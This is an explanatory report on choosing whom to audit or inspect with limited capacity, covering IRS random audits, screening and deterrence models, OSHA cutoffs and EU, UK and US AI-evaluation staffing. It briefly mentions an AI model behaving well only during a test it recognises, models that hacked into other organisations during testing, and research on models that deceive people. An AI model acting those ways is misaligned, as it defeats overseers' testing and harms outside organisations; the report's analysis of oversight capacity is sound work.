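The IRS blamed declining resources. For 2017 and 2019, it cut samples of more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 only after drawing them, because managers had not forecast staffing needs in time. The software generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who can try several seeds can pick one that selects a particular taxpayer. The IRS had fixed the seeds for the original samples in advance, but it weakened this safeguard by not recording the new seeds before making the cut. TIGTA investigated after a news report questioned whether the selection was random. It found no misconduct but could not rule out the risk that someone had picked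 a seed to select a particular taxpayer.

For tax year 2019 the IRS tried a new sample design alongside the old one, then dropped the old one before fully evaluating the results. It now uses models to help choose two samples. One has 1,500 returns and gives every return a chance of selection, but groups returns by how much they could reveal about new kinds of misreporting. The other has 2,500 returns and favours those with a high predicted adjustment. The IRS skipped the second sample for 2020 because of the pandemic backlog.

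The new design resembles the simulated mix, but when the IRS draws both samples, about 63 per cent of the returns are targeted, compared with 90 per cent in the simulation. Under the old method, cutting a sample from 14,200 returns to 1,500 would roughly triple the typical error. Better-chosen groups could offset some of that increase, but IRS officials still expect less certain estimates. They also expect problems with particular kinds of income and tax credits. The sample used to include more than 2,500 claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit each year and now includes fewer than 500.

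The IRS is exploring ways to fill the gaps with data from its ordinary audits. That would bring back the problem of selective data. Weighting works only if the agency knows each return's chance of selection, which it doesn't when an auditor picks returns by judgement.

The IRS now has fewer staff to solve this problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency's research office lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out only two of 16 recommendations from three GAO reports, including the one on the redesigned sample.

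The tax-gap estimates are also out of date. Barry Johnson, a former IRS official, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed an update due in autumn 2025. The previous estimate, from October 2024, projected that people and businesses had failed to pay $696 billion on time for tax year 2022, but it relied partly on audits of individual returns from 2014 to 2016. Johnson says that a research programme he set up at the IRS is still in place. The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing the method. In October 2026, The New Republic's *Trump Hides IRS Report on How His Tax Cuts Have Ruined America* mentioned that the IRS had been criticised for withholding the tax-gap report.

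### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

Random audits burden people the agency has no reason to suspect. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, calls them "guinea pigs" in *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024). They may have to pay an adviser and spend days finding documents, and the audit can be stressful even if they have paid everything they owe.

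The main reply is that without random audits, compliant people may face more audits overall. After a congressional hearing in 1995, the IRS came under pressure to stop its random audits, and it did not resume them for about a decade. In the meantime it could not update its selection formulas. The Taxpayer Advocate Service thinks the old formulas probably led to more audits of compliant taxpayers and reduced revenue, though it gives no measurement of either effect.

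The simulation by Henderson and colleagues suggests that choosing a small share of audits at random adds little to the burden of fruitless audits. When all audits went to the returns with the highest predictions, 36.5 per cent led to no change. When a tenth were chosen at random, the rate rose to 38.3 per cent, which is about 11 more fruitless audits a year out of 600. A fully random programme would have added about 100. An agency can also reduce the burden by giving low-risk returns a smaller chance of selection, as long as that chance is not zero.

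The Taxpayer Advocate Service would keep random audits, but it wants Congress to compensate people whose audits lead to no change to their returns. It also wants Congress to consider waiving any tax, interest and penalties that result from the audits, except in cases of fraud. A waiver could improve the data, because people might be more open with auditors if they did not risk a bill. In 1995 a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the cost of going through a random audit, but Congress did not adopt it.

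Compensation would be cheap. If half of 4,000 random audits led to no change and each of those taxpayers received $3,000, the total would be $6 million a year. The IRS collected $6.5 billion from audits in fiscal 2025, even after a 35 per cent fall, according to CBS News. A waiver would cost more because the agency would give up any tax the random audits found.

### Searching without a memory

An organisation may also have to select at random because it cannot track whom it has already checked. Airport staff, for example, may not know which passengers their colleagues searched last month. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, worked out how such a screener should use information about risk.

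Suppose exactly one person in a population of N is an offender, and pᵢ is the probability that it is person i. At each check, the screener picks person i with chance qᵢ, regardless of who came before. If person i is the offender, the screener will need 1/qᵢ checks on average to find them. Averaging over everyone who might be the offender gives the expected number of checks:

μ = Σ pᵢ / qᵢ.

If the screener picks everyone with equal chance, qᵢ is 1/N and μ is N. Checking people in proportion to their risk, so that qᵢ = pᵢ, does no better on average, because every term in the sum is then 1 and μ is again N. The screener finds a high-risk offender sooner, but wastes so many checks on the same innocent high-risk people that the advantage disappears.

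To find the best chances, consider moving a little of the screener's attention from one person to another. Raising qᵢ slightly reduces μ at a rate of pᵢ/qᵢ². If that rate were higher for one person than for another, shifting attention towards the first would help. At the best allocation the rate must therefore be the same for everyone, which means that qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Since the chances must add up to 1,

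qᵢ = √pᵢ / Σ√pⱼ, and μ = (Σ√pⱼ)².

With two people whose probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance of checking the riskier person | Average checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 1/2 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.0 |
| In proportion to risk | 4/5 | 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.0 |
| Square root of risk | 2/3 | 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Down the list, with a record | Always first | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |

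The square-root rule's advantage is larger in a crowd. Suppose there are 1,000 people, ten of whom each have a 5 per cent chance of being the offender, while the other 990 share the remaining 50 per cent equally. Finding the offender would take 1,000 checks on average under either equal or proportional checking, and about 600 under the square-root rule. Each of the ten is 99 times as likely to be the offender as each of the other 990, but under the square-root rule the screener checks them only about ten times as often.

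A screener who remembers past checks should work down the list from the highest risk and check each person once. In the crowd, that would take about 256 checks on average. Keeping a record of checks would often help more than improving the sampling rule. Most inspectorates and tax agencies keep records of their reviews, so the square-root rule gives them little reason to choose at random.

The rule also assumes that the screener can keep checking people. If the screener had time for only one check in the two-person example, picking the riskier person would find the offender 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent under the square-root rule.

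Keeping records helps less if a check can miss the offender, because even a screener working down a list then has to recheck people. Press extends the rule to this case by making the best chance of selecting person i proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), where sᵢ is the probability that a check exposes person i if they are the offender. Suppose two suspects are equally likely to be the offender, but a check would always expose the first and would expose the second only a quarter of the time. The screener should check the second twice as often as the first.

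## What happens when targets respond to the selection rule?

Press's screener looks for an offender who behaves the same way whatever the screener does. Most workplaces, taxpayers and benefit claimants can instead give up a violation if review becomes likely, move it somewhere reviewers seldom look, or change the data that would get them selected. The selection rule therefore affects both how many violations occur and how many of them reviewers find.

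### When a violation stops paying

Suppose a target gains g from a violation. If reviewers catch it, it loses the gain and pays a fine of F. If its chance of review is p and a review always exposes the violation, its expected payoff is

(1 − p)g − pF.

The expected profit from violating falls to zero when p = g/(g + F), where p is the chance of review, g is the gain and F is the fine. A target that cares only about money has no reason to violate once its chance of review reaches that level. With a gain of 10 and a fine of 90, the level is 10/100, or 10 per cent.

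An inspectorate with 100 such targets can deter all of them by reviewing ten at random. If it can review only five, each target has a 5 per cent chance of being reviewed. The expected gain from a violation is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so all 100 violate.

It would do better to name 50 targets publicly and make all five reviews among them. Each of the 50 then has a 10 per cent chance of review and complies. The other 50 know that nobody will visit, so they violate and keep the full gain of 10. A company with sites in both groups might move its violations to the unnamed ones. Even so, the number of violations falls from 100 to as few as 50. The reviewers visit only compliant targets and find nothing, so a manager who judged them by their hit rate would conclude that the reviews were useless.

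This works only if the targets know which group they are in. If the inspectorate kept the 50 names secret, every target would still expect a 5 per cent chance of inspection and violate. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) uses similar reasoning to show that occasional crackdowns, or periods of especially heavy surveillance, can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

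Concentrating reviews on fewer targets can reduce deterrence when some targets gain less from a violation than others. Suppose 60 of the 100 targets gain only 4 from a violation, so that a 4.3 per cent chance of review deters them. Five reviews spread evenly across all 100 targets would deter those 60, while five reviews confined to a randomly chosen group of 50 would deter only that group. An inspectorate that knew each target's gain could deter 84 by giving each of the 60 a 4.3 per cent chance of review and using the remaining review capacity on 24 of the others.

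A larger fine can reduce the number of reviews needed. If F were 190, a 5 per cent chance of review would be enough, so five reviews would deter all 100 targets. But the law usually limits fines. The US penalty for negligently underreporting income is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020, *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*). Someone who underpays by $1,000 and gets caught owes the $1,000 plus $200. Underpaying therefore stops being worthwhile only when the chance of an audit reaches 1,000/1,200, or 83 per cent, but the IRS can audit under 1 per cent of returns a year.

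Most people must therefore be honest for other reasons. Employers report wages to the IRS, so it can detect many false returns without an audit, and many people dislike cheating. The simple condition fits people's behavior better where nobody else reports the income, since people misreport much of it.

### Audit games

In an audit game, a defender commits to a probability of reviewing each target, such as a patient record that someone might misuse. An attacker learns those probabilities and then picks the target with the highest expected payoff.

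Suppose a hospital has one auditor, who can check one of two records. A curious employee gains 30 from looking at a celebrity's record and 10 from looking at a neighbour's. If the auditor checks the record the employee opened, the employee gains nothing and pays a fine of 10.

| Chance of checking the celebrity's record | Chance of checking the neighbour's | Payoff from opening the celebrity's | Payoff from opening the neighbour's |
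|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −10 | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 67% | 33% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the hospital always checks the celebrity's record, the employee can open the neighbour's unchecked, for a payoff of 10. Checking each record half the time also leaves a payoff of 10. The best rule makes the two records equally attractive to the employee, which reduces the payoff to 3.3. To deter the employee completely, the hospital would need to check the celebrity's record with a 75 per cent chance and the neighbour's with a 50 per cent chance, which requires 1.25 auditors. It could also keep one auditor and raise the fine to about 17.3.

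Punishment can also hurt the organisation that imposes it. Blocki and colleagues include the harm from a fearful workplace and the expense of keeping spare staff in case someone has to be suspended. Their defender therefore chooses the level of punishment and the review chances together. The method supposes in turn that each target is the attacker's best choice. For each target, it tries many levels of punishment and works out the defender's best review chances at each level. It has to try many levels because the defender's results can improve, worsen and improve again as punishment rises.

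Rules about who may review what can also prevent deterrence. Suppose the hospital has two celebrity records and only one senior auditor with permission to open them. Deterring the employee would require a 75 per cent chance of an audit for each record, which would take 1.5 senior auditors. With one, the hospital can do no better than 50 per cent for each, which leaves the employee an expected payoff of 10.

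Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than its privacy officers can investigate. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, argue that ranking types of alert by the harm a violation would do is inadequate, because violators can choose the types that auditors reach last. Their method randomises the order in which auditors check the alert types and caps the time they spend on each. It clearly outperformed simpler rules on six weeks of the hospital's logs. That comparison assumes that violators know the auditing policy and respond in the way that suits them best, so it does not show that real employees would behave better.

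### When there are too few audits to keep claims honest

A target's chance of review can also depend on what other targets do. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this for benefit claims, loan applications and other cases where people report facts about themselves and an agency can check only some of the reports.

Das and colleagues assume a very large population in which each person has a true type, such as a level of need, and higher reported types bring higher payments. An audit always reveals whether a report is false. The penalty for a false report is at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if they were certain of an audit. The agency announces its policy in advance and can make it depend on the overall pattern of reports. If several patterns of behaviour are stable, they assume that people settle on the one that is worst for the agency.

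Below a certain budget, no policy can rule out a situation in which everyone claims the highest type. For n people, the limit is

n × (highest payment − next highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit of $500 or $400, only 200 qualify for the higher amount, and the penalty for wrongly claiming it is $1,000, including repayment. The limit is then 1,000 × $100/$1,000 = 100 audits. If the agency has 90 audits and everyone claims $500, each claimant has a 9 per cent chance of an audit. A false claim is then worth $500 − 0.09 × $1,000 = $410, more than the honest $400, so no one who is lying has a reason to stop. With 110 audits, a false claim would be worth $390, and people would start to tell the truth.

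Honesty is also stable with 90 audits. If only the 200 eligible people claimed $500, the agency could audit 45 per cent of them, and a false claim would be worth just $50. The same number of audits could therefore lead to nearly universal honesty or nearly universal fraud, depending on what people expect others to do. Above the limit, the agency can rule out nearly universal fraud by promising to put all its audits on the highest claims if too many people make them. Its best policy may still allow some false claims.

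Where there are no fines, a lottery can help keep people honest. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, consider a government with more work permits to give out than applications it can check. If it awards 90 permits on merit and checks 80 of the winners, a weak applicant who lied well enough to win one would have about an 11 per cent chance of escaping a check. If the government also draws lots for another ten permits among up to 90 honest weaker applicants, each has at least the same chance of getting a permit without lying.

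*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) asks which claims an organisation should check. In its example, a lender accepts applicants who score well enough. An applicant who falls short can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake an income figure for 0.3 or fake an asset figure for 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 units worse off than getting the loan.

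Faking assets saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so a 0.4/2, or 20 per cent, chance of detection deters it. Faking income saves 0.3, so a 15 per cent chance is enough. A lender that checked only assets would push the applicant into faking income. If the lender raised the chance of detecting each kind of faking from 5 to 40 per cent, the applicant would earn the credential.

An extra audit is most valuable as a deterrent where many applicants are close to giving up a false claim and where stopping them is valuable. Suppose a lender checks 10 per cent of income claims and 10 per cent of asset claims. If 50 people would stop faking income at a rate of 11 per cent, but those who fake assets would stop only at 30 per cent, the next few checks should go to income, even if the false asset claims are larger. This rule assumes that people do not switch from one kind of false claim to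 another.

If people can switch which claim they fake and there is a hard cap on inspections, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. The organisation has to compare combinations of inspections, because checking one claim may achieve nothing unless it also checks the others that the same person could fake. This difficulty disappears if the organisation can buy each extra inspection at a fixed price and only wants to deter fakes. An organisation with no spare capacity cannot buy extra inspections, at least in the short run.

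Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that some faking usually remains under the best policy. Only a high chance of detection deters people who lose little when caught, and if the organisation must check everyone at the same rate, deterring them may cost more than it is worth. Remaining violations are therefore weak evidence that a review programme has failed.

### Competing to avoid inspection

A regulator can also make future inspections part of the punishment. If being caught moves a firm into a group that inspectors visit more often, at a further cost of L to the firm, the chance of review needed to deter it falls to g/(g + F + L). In the first example, an L of 25 would reduce that chance from 10 to 8 per cent.

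If a regulator reserves a fixed number of inspections for past violators, each violator's chance of inspection falls as the group grows. Suppose the regulator has 30 inspections a year for 100 firms and reserves 20 for past violators. Each firm in that group has an 80 per cent chance of inspection if the group contains 25 firms, but only a 33 per cent chance if it contains 60, so the threat weakens just when violations are common.

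*Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity* (Liu and Neilson, 2013) avoids this by making firms compete. The regulator ranks the firms it has inspected by their emissions and puts a fixed number of the worst in the targeted group. A firm has to emit less than its rivals to stay out, however much they all emit. *Controlling Pollution with Fixed Inspection Capacity* (Liu, 2008) uses an earlier version of the model that also includes a fixed penalty for emissions above a standard, so an inspected firm has two reasons to cut emissions.

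In the 2013 simulations, the regulator did best when it gave about two-thirds of inspections to the targeted group and inspected those firms with high probability. Contests often beat schemes that ignored past results, even when the regulator divided its inspections imperfectly. But a contest always puts some firms in the targeted group, even if every firm complies. Firms could also weaken a contest by agreeing not to compete.

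These figures come from simulated firms, and people may react less strongly. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) ran a laboratory experiment on an older two-group scheme, in which participants moved between groups depending on whether inspectors had found them compliant. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, which they attribute to participants' limited ability to work out the best strategy.

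### Did workplaces respond to OSHA's cutoffs?

OSHA's old lists allow a test on real workplaces. They included workplaces just above a cutoff for injury rates but not those just below it, which were probably about equally dangerous. Johnson and colleagues compared these two groups using the lists from 2001 to 2010. Crossing the cutoff for the primary list raised the chance of an inspection in that year or the next by 31 percentage points, and crossing the cutoff for the secondary list raised it by 30 points.

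To separate the effect of the threat of inspection from the effect of inspection itself, the analysis covered only workplaces that the programme had not selected for inspection. If the threat mattered, workplaces just above a cutoff should have had fewer serious injuries the next year than those just below. The table gives the estimated difference with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Cutoff and area offices | Difference in serious injuries | Range |
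|---|---|---|
| Primary list, offices that had started it | 0% | −11% to +12% |
| Secondary list, offices that had started it | −3% | −12% to +7% |
| Secondary list, offices that never started it | +2% | −4% to +8% |

None of the comparisons shows an improvement. The first two are too imprecise to rule out an improvement as large as the 9 per cent reduction that Johnson and colleagues estimate for an actual inspection. The third is more precise but tests a weaker threat, because an employer who knew that the local office never reached its secondary list had little reason to expect an inspection.

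Johnson and colleagues also looked for signs that employers had understated their figures to stay off the lists. If many had done so, unusually many workplaces would fall just below the cutoffs and unusually few just above. They found no such bunching at either cutoff.

Employers' limited information helps explain why they did not respond. OSHA kept its lists secret, based them on injury rates from two years earlier and usually changed the cutoffs every year. A manager recording injuries in 2004 could not have known that the cutoff for 2006 would be 12, and a manager in 2006 might not have known which side of it the workplace was on. The p in the deterrence condition is the chance of review that a target believes it faces, and for these managers it may have been nearly the same on both sides of the cutoff.

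The results are therefore good evidence that an unannounced increase in the chance of inspection does little by itself. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a threat that employers know about. Comparing workplaces on either side of a cutoff also cannot measure deterrence that affects all workplaces equally, such as a general fear of OSHA, because it would reduce injuries on both sides.

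Bunching may also have been absent because employers wanted to cheat but thought it too risky. OSHA audited a random sample of injury reports against employers' own logs and imposed large fines for false reports. A fixed cutoff, published in advance and without such checks, might produce more bunching.

### A threat that people could see

Chassang and colleagues tested audit threats that people knew about. In their model, everyone owes the same amount and can settle for slightly less, and the government audits only those who don't settle.

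Suppose 100 people owe $100 each, the settlement price is $90, and the government can audit one person. If it chooses at random and nobody settles, each person has a 1 per cent chance of an audit and expects to pay $1, so nobody has a reason to settle. But if everyone else settles, the one person who refuses is certain to be audited and pays $100 instead of $90. Universal refusal and universal settlement are therefore both stable, as with the 90 benefit audits.

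Publishing the order of audits removes the bad outcome, at least in theory. The first person on the list is certain to be audited and so settles. The second person predicts this, sees that they are now first in line, and settles too. Everyone further down the list reasons the same way, so one auditor is enough for all 100 people.

The chain breaks if some people cannot pay, because each of them uses up an audit. If the government can audit a share α of a large population and a share q cannot pay, only the first α/q of the list settles. For example, if it can audit 10 per cent and 20 per cent cannot pay, only the first half of the list settles.

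In 2020, Chassang and colleagues tried this online with 800 participants playing for money in groups of ten. Each group could expect two audits. Eight members of each group had up to 30 seconds to settle a debt of 100 points, at a price that rose from 80 to 92 points. The other two were unable to settle.

| What participants knew | Share who settled, of those able to |
|---|---|
| Audits are random | 47.7% |
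| Their place in the audit order | 54.4% |
| Their place, and how many in the group had settled | 59.6% |
| The same, plus their current place after others had settled | 66.6% |

Knowing the order helped, but theory predicted that nearly everyone who could settle would do so, and that the extra information would make almost no difference in a large group. Chassang and colleagues suggest that many participants did not follow the chain of reasoning. People who were told their current place had less to work out, since anyone first or second in line could see that an audit was certain.

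*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) reports similar evidence from a field trial in Lima, Peru, although the threat was tax collection, not an audit. The trial covered 13,432 property taxpayers in one district. The new method ranked them by expected revenue per unit of capacity used, much like ranking reviews by benefit per week. The district then threatened taxpayers in batches small enough that it could carry out its threats. When people paid, it used the freed capacity to threaten the next batch.

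In an earlier abstract of the same title, Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon reported that this raised revenue by 9.4 per cent over five months compared with the district's usual policy. Kapon and colleagues estimate a gain of roughly 10 per cent for a fixed number of collection actions.

The results may differ because the taxpayers in Lima received a clear warning and the workplaces near OSHA's cutoffs received none. They may also differ because a household can pay a tax bill in a day, whereas a factory may need months and new equipment to reduce its injuries. A warning from OSHA might therefore work less well than the one in Lima.

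### Publishing the rule or keeping it secret

An organisation can publish its selection rule without revealing which targets it will review. In the example with five reviews, the inspectorate has to say which 50 targets are in the group, but it can keep secret which five it will visit. Secrecy matters where a target could tidy up before a visit, much as an AI model can behave well during a test it recognises.

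The case for publishing the selection rule is strongest when capacity is too small to deter everyone. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes a similar argument about exams, comparing students to speeding drivers. When learning takes a lot of effort, incentives have to be concentrated by telling students exactly what the test requires. But they may then ignore everything else, just as drivers who know where the police are may speed on other roads.

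An inspectorate with enough reviews to deter every target would do better to announce the overall chance of review but not which targets it will review. In the first example, ten random reviews deter all 100 targets only because no target knows it will be skipped. If the inspectorate published the ten names, the other 90 targets could violate without risking review.

Publishing how a score works carries a different risk, because targets can change the data instead of their behaviour. One response is to keep the formula secret, as the FDA does with its weights for drug plants. This makes the score harder to manipulate, but it also keeps plants from knowing which improvements would lower their priority. Another response is to publish the criteria and check the data, as OSHA did with injury reports. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that such checks let an organisation keep using a measure that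 predicts risk well but is easy to fake. However, the checks take time away from ordinary reviews.

A regulator can partly avoid this problem by running a contest, in which it announces that it will target the worst performers. A firm then can't settle just below a published cutoff, because the cutoff depends on how its rivals perform. Firms can still falsify their figures unless inspectors measure performance themselves, as inspectors do in Liu and Neilson's model.

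A published order of priority may also seem unfair, since two people who owe the same amount can face very different chances of an audit. Chassang and colleagues reply that everyone who settles pays the same price, so the order affects only those who refuse. This defence is weaker for workplace safety, because if an inspectorate publicly concentrates on half its factories, the risk falls on workers in the other half, who have not refused anything.

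OSHA could test whether the threat of inspection reduces injuries by telling a random half of the workplaces on its list that an inspection is likely, then comparing injuries in the two groups before any inspector arrives. It would have to check the injury logs in both groups, because a warned employer has a reason to hide injuries as well as to prevent them.

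## How many AI models need evaluating, and how many people can do it?

OSHA's inspection lists have included thousands of workplaces, and the IRS chooses from millions of tax returns. AI evaluators have dozens of models to choose from, but evaluating one can take a team weeks. In a *full evaluation*, specialists examine a model in depth. Much of the work is *elicitation*, meaning the effort, tools and computing that testers use to draw out what a model can do.

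### What the EU threshold requires

The best-known legal threshold for AI models is in the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". According to Steptoe, a law firm, a model enters this group if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the *systemic-risk threshold*.

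Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

Llama 3.1 is therefore nearly four times over the line.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists risk assessment, risk mitigation and incident reporting among the extra duties. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) also lists model evaluation, so developers have to test their own models.

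The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has the power to evaluate models but no duty to test every one. It can evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when the scientific panel raises an alert (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it started by writing to companies. On 29 August it sent formal questions about safety and security to some leading developers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Staff have to read and follow up all the replies, whether or not they then test a model.

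### Dozens of models, and many more releases

*Article 52.6*, as worded on myctrl.tools, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has separately identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but cannot rule out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33.

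Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Many developers do not disclose enough to calculate training compute, so Epoch estimates it for some models from their test scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could put Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch estimates at 1.6 × 10^25, below the threshold.

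The count also leaves out more than a year of releases, because its newest entries date from mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. If the number grows to those totals at a constant percentage rate from 33 in mid-2025, there would be roughly 50 to 80 models by December 2026, and another 20 to 75 over the following year. A higher threshold would shorten the list only temporarily. Epoch AI separately projects that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030.

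The number of new models each year matters more for staffing than the total. GPT-4, released in 2023, is still on Epoch AI's list, but few evaluators would spend weeks on it now.

Updates add to evaluators' work because they can change what a model is able or willing to do, even though Epoch AI counts different releases built on the same large model as one. A company that released four models every seven weeks would release about 30 a year. Some might need only a short check, but evaluators would have to look at each one to know that.

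Models that companies use only internally are harder to count because nobody has to announce them, but they can still do harm. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). The AI Act covers models placed on the EU market, so it is less clear how far it applies to purely internal ones.

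### Europe's testers

In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Those are official figures, from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports. Other counts are close:

| Date | Figure | Source |
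|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | More than 125 in the whole office | The Commission's own web page |
| Late July | 36 in the unit that evaluates models | The Next Web |
| About 1 August | 71 in the safety and compliance units together | Politis |
| August | About 145 in the whole office, about 35 on the most powerful models | Dagens PS |

The oldest figure comes from the European Commission's *European AI Office*. The count of 36 comes from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the combined figure for the two units. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the total comes from a Commission official, and the 35 is an estimate by AI researcher Théophile Touzet.

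A higher total of about 165 also circulated in August. It appears in Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, and seems to come from adding 40 advertised but still unfilled posts to the old figure of 125. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), about 40 openings are expected during 2027, if the budget allows. They include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so they will add fewer than 40 testers.

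Filling all 40 would bring the two enforcement units to about 111 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The shortfall is probably larger than 49, because the two units also enforce other parts of the Act. Their workload is also growing, as the AI Office now supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can advise the office, but they are not extra full-time staff.

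The UK has more people who can test models, although it has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million per financial year and access to leading models before release. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Many of its technical staff also research how to make models safer, so not all of them are available for testing.

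### Six, eight or nine times the American budget

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

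Reports differ on how far US funding falls behind the UK's. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said the British institute had almost six times as much funding as its US counterpart. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the British budget at about eight times the American one.

Most of the difference comes from a $10 million loan that the US centre is getting from a federal technology fund over two years. Transformer adds half of the loan to the centre's regular budget of $10 million, for a total of $15 million this year. At the exchange rate of October 2026, £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times the total and 8.9 times the regular budget. A weaker pound would bring the second ratio closer to eight. The total is what the centre can spend this year, but the regular budget is a better guide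 to how many permanent staff it can afford.

The gap is likely to grow. In October the British government announced an additional £120 million for its institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A US House committee has approved a bill that would give the US centre $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

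Transformer also says the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If the institute still employs around 250 people, the centre has at most about 80, and some of those will be administrators or work on standards.

Private evaluators add some capacity. METR measures, among other things, how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people. Neither has legal powers, so both depend on developers for access.

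### A rough ratio of demand to capacity

These figures allow a crude estimate of whether the AI Office could test every new model above the threshold. The weakest input is how long an evaluation takes. The few days of access that testers described to Axios limit how long they can work on a model, but don't show how much work a thorough test needs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New models above the threshold | 40 a year | Within the range of 20 to 75 implied by the forecast |
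| Updates worth checking | 80 a year | Guess: two per new model |
| Powerful models used only internally | 10 a year | Guess |
| Full evaluation of a new or internal model | 24 reviewer-weeks | Guess: six people for four weeks |
| Check of an update | 4 reviewer-weeks | Guess |
| Staff in the EU safety unit | 40 | Official figure, rounded down |
| Time each spends testing | 22 weeks a year | Guess: half of a working year |

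The 50 full evaluations would take 1,200 reviewer-weeks and the 80 update checks another 320, for a total of 1,520. The unit's 40 people, working 22 weeks each, would supply 880. Demand would be about 1.7 times capacity, and meeting it would take about 69 people.

The ratio depends heavily on the guesses. It would be about 1.0 if a full evaluation took 12 reviewer-weeks and 3.1 if it took 48. The number of models matters about as much. The ratio would be 1.0 with 20 new models and 40 updates a year, and 3.0 with 75 new models and 150 updates. Combining the low values gives 0.6, and combining the high ones gives 5.3. A shortage therefore looks likely but is not certain, and knowing how long evaluations take would narrow the range more than a better count of staff.

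Evaluators could meet the estimated demand if they pooled their work. Suppose the UK has 100 testers, the US 30, and METR and Apollo Research 60 between them, and each tester spends a quarter of the year testing models. The share of time and all the headcounts except the UK's are guesses. Together with the EU's 880 weeks, that makes about 2,970 weeks, nearly twice the estimated demand. But each body would have to accept the others' results, and developers would have to let them share what they found. Governments may also want to do some tests themselves, especially on weapons or attacks on their own infrastructure.

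An annual total also doesn't show peaks in demand. Suppose three developers each offer a new model for testing in the same fortnight. Three full evaluations would need 72 reviewer-weeks, so 36 people would have to work on nothing else for two weeks. By Stan's count, that is the entire EU evaluation unit. Those people would also need the right mix of skills, because a cybersecurity specialist with free time cannot easily test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon.

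### Why the posts are hard to fill

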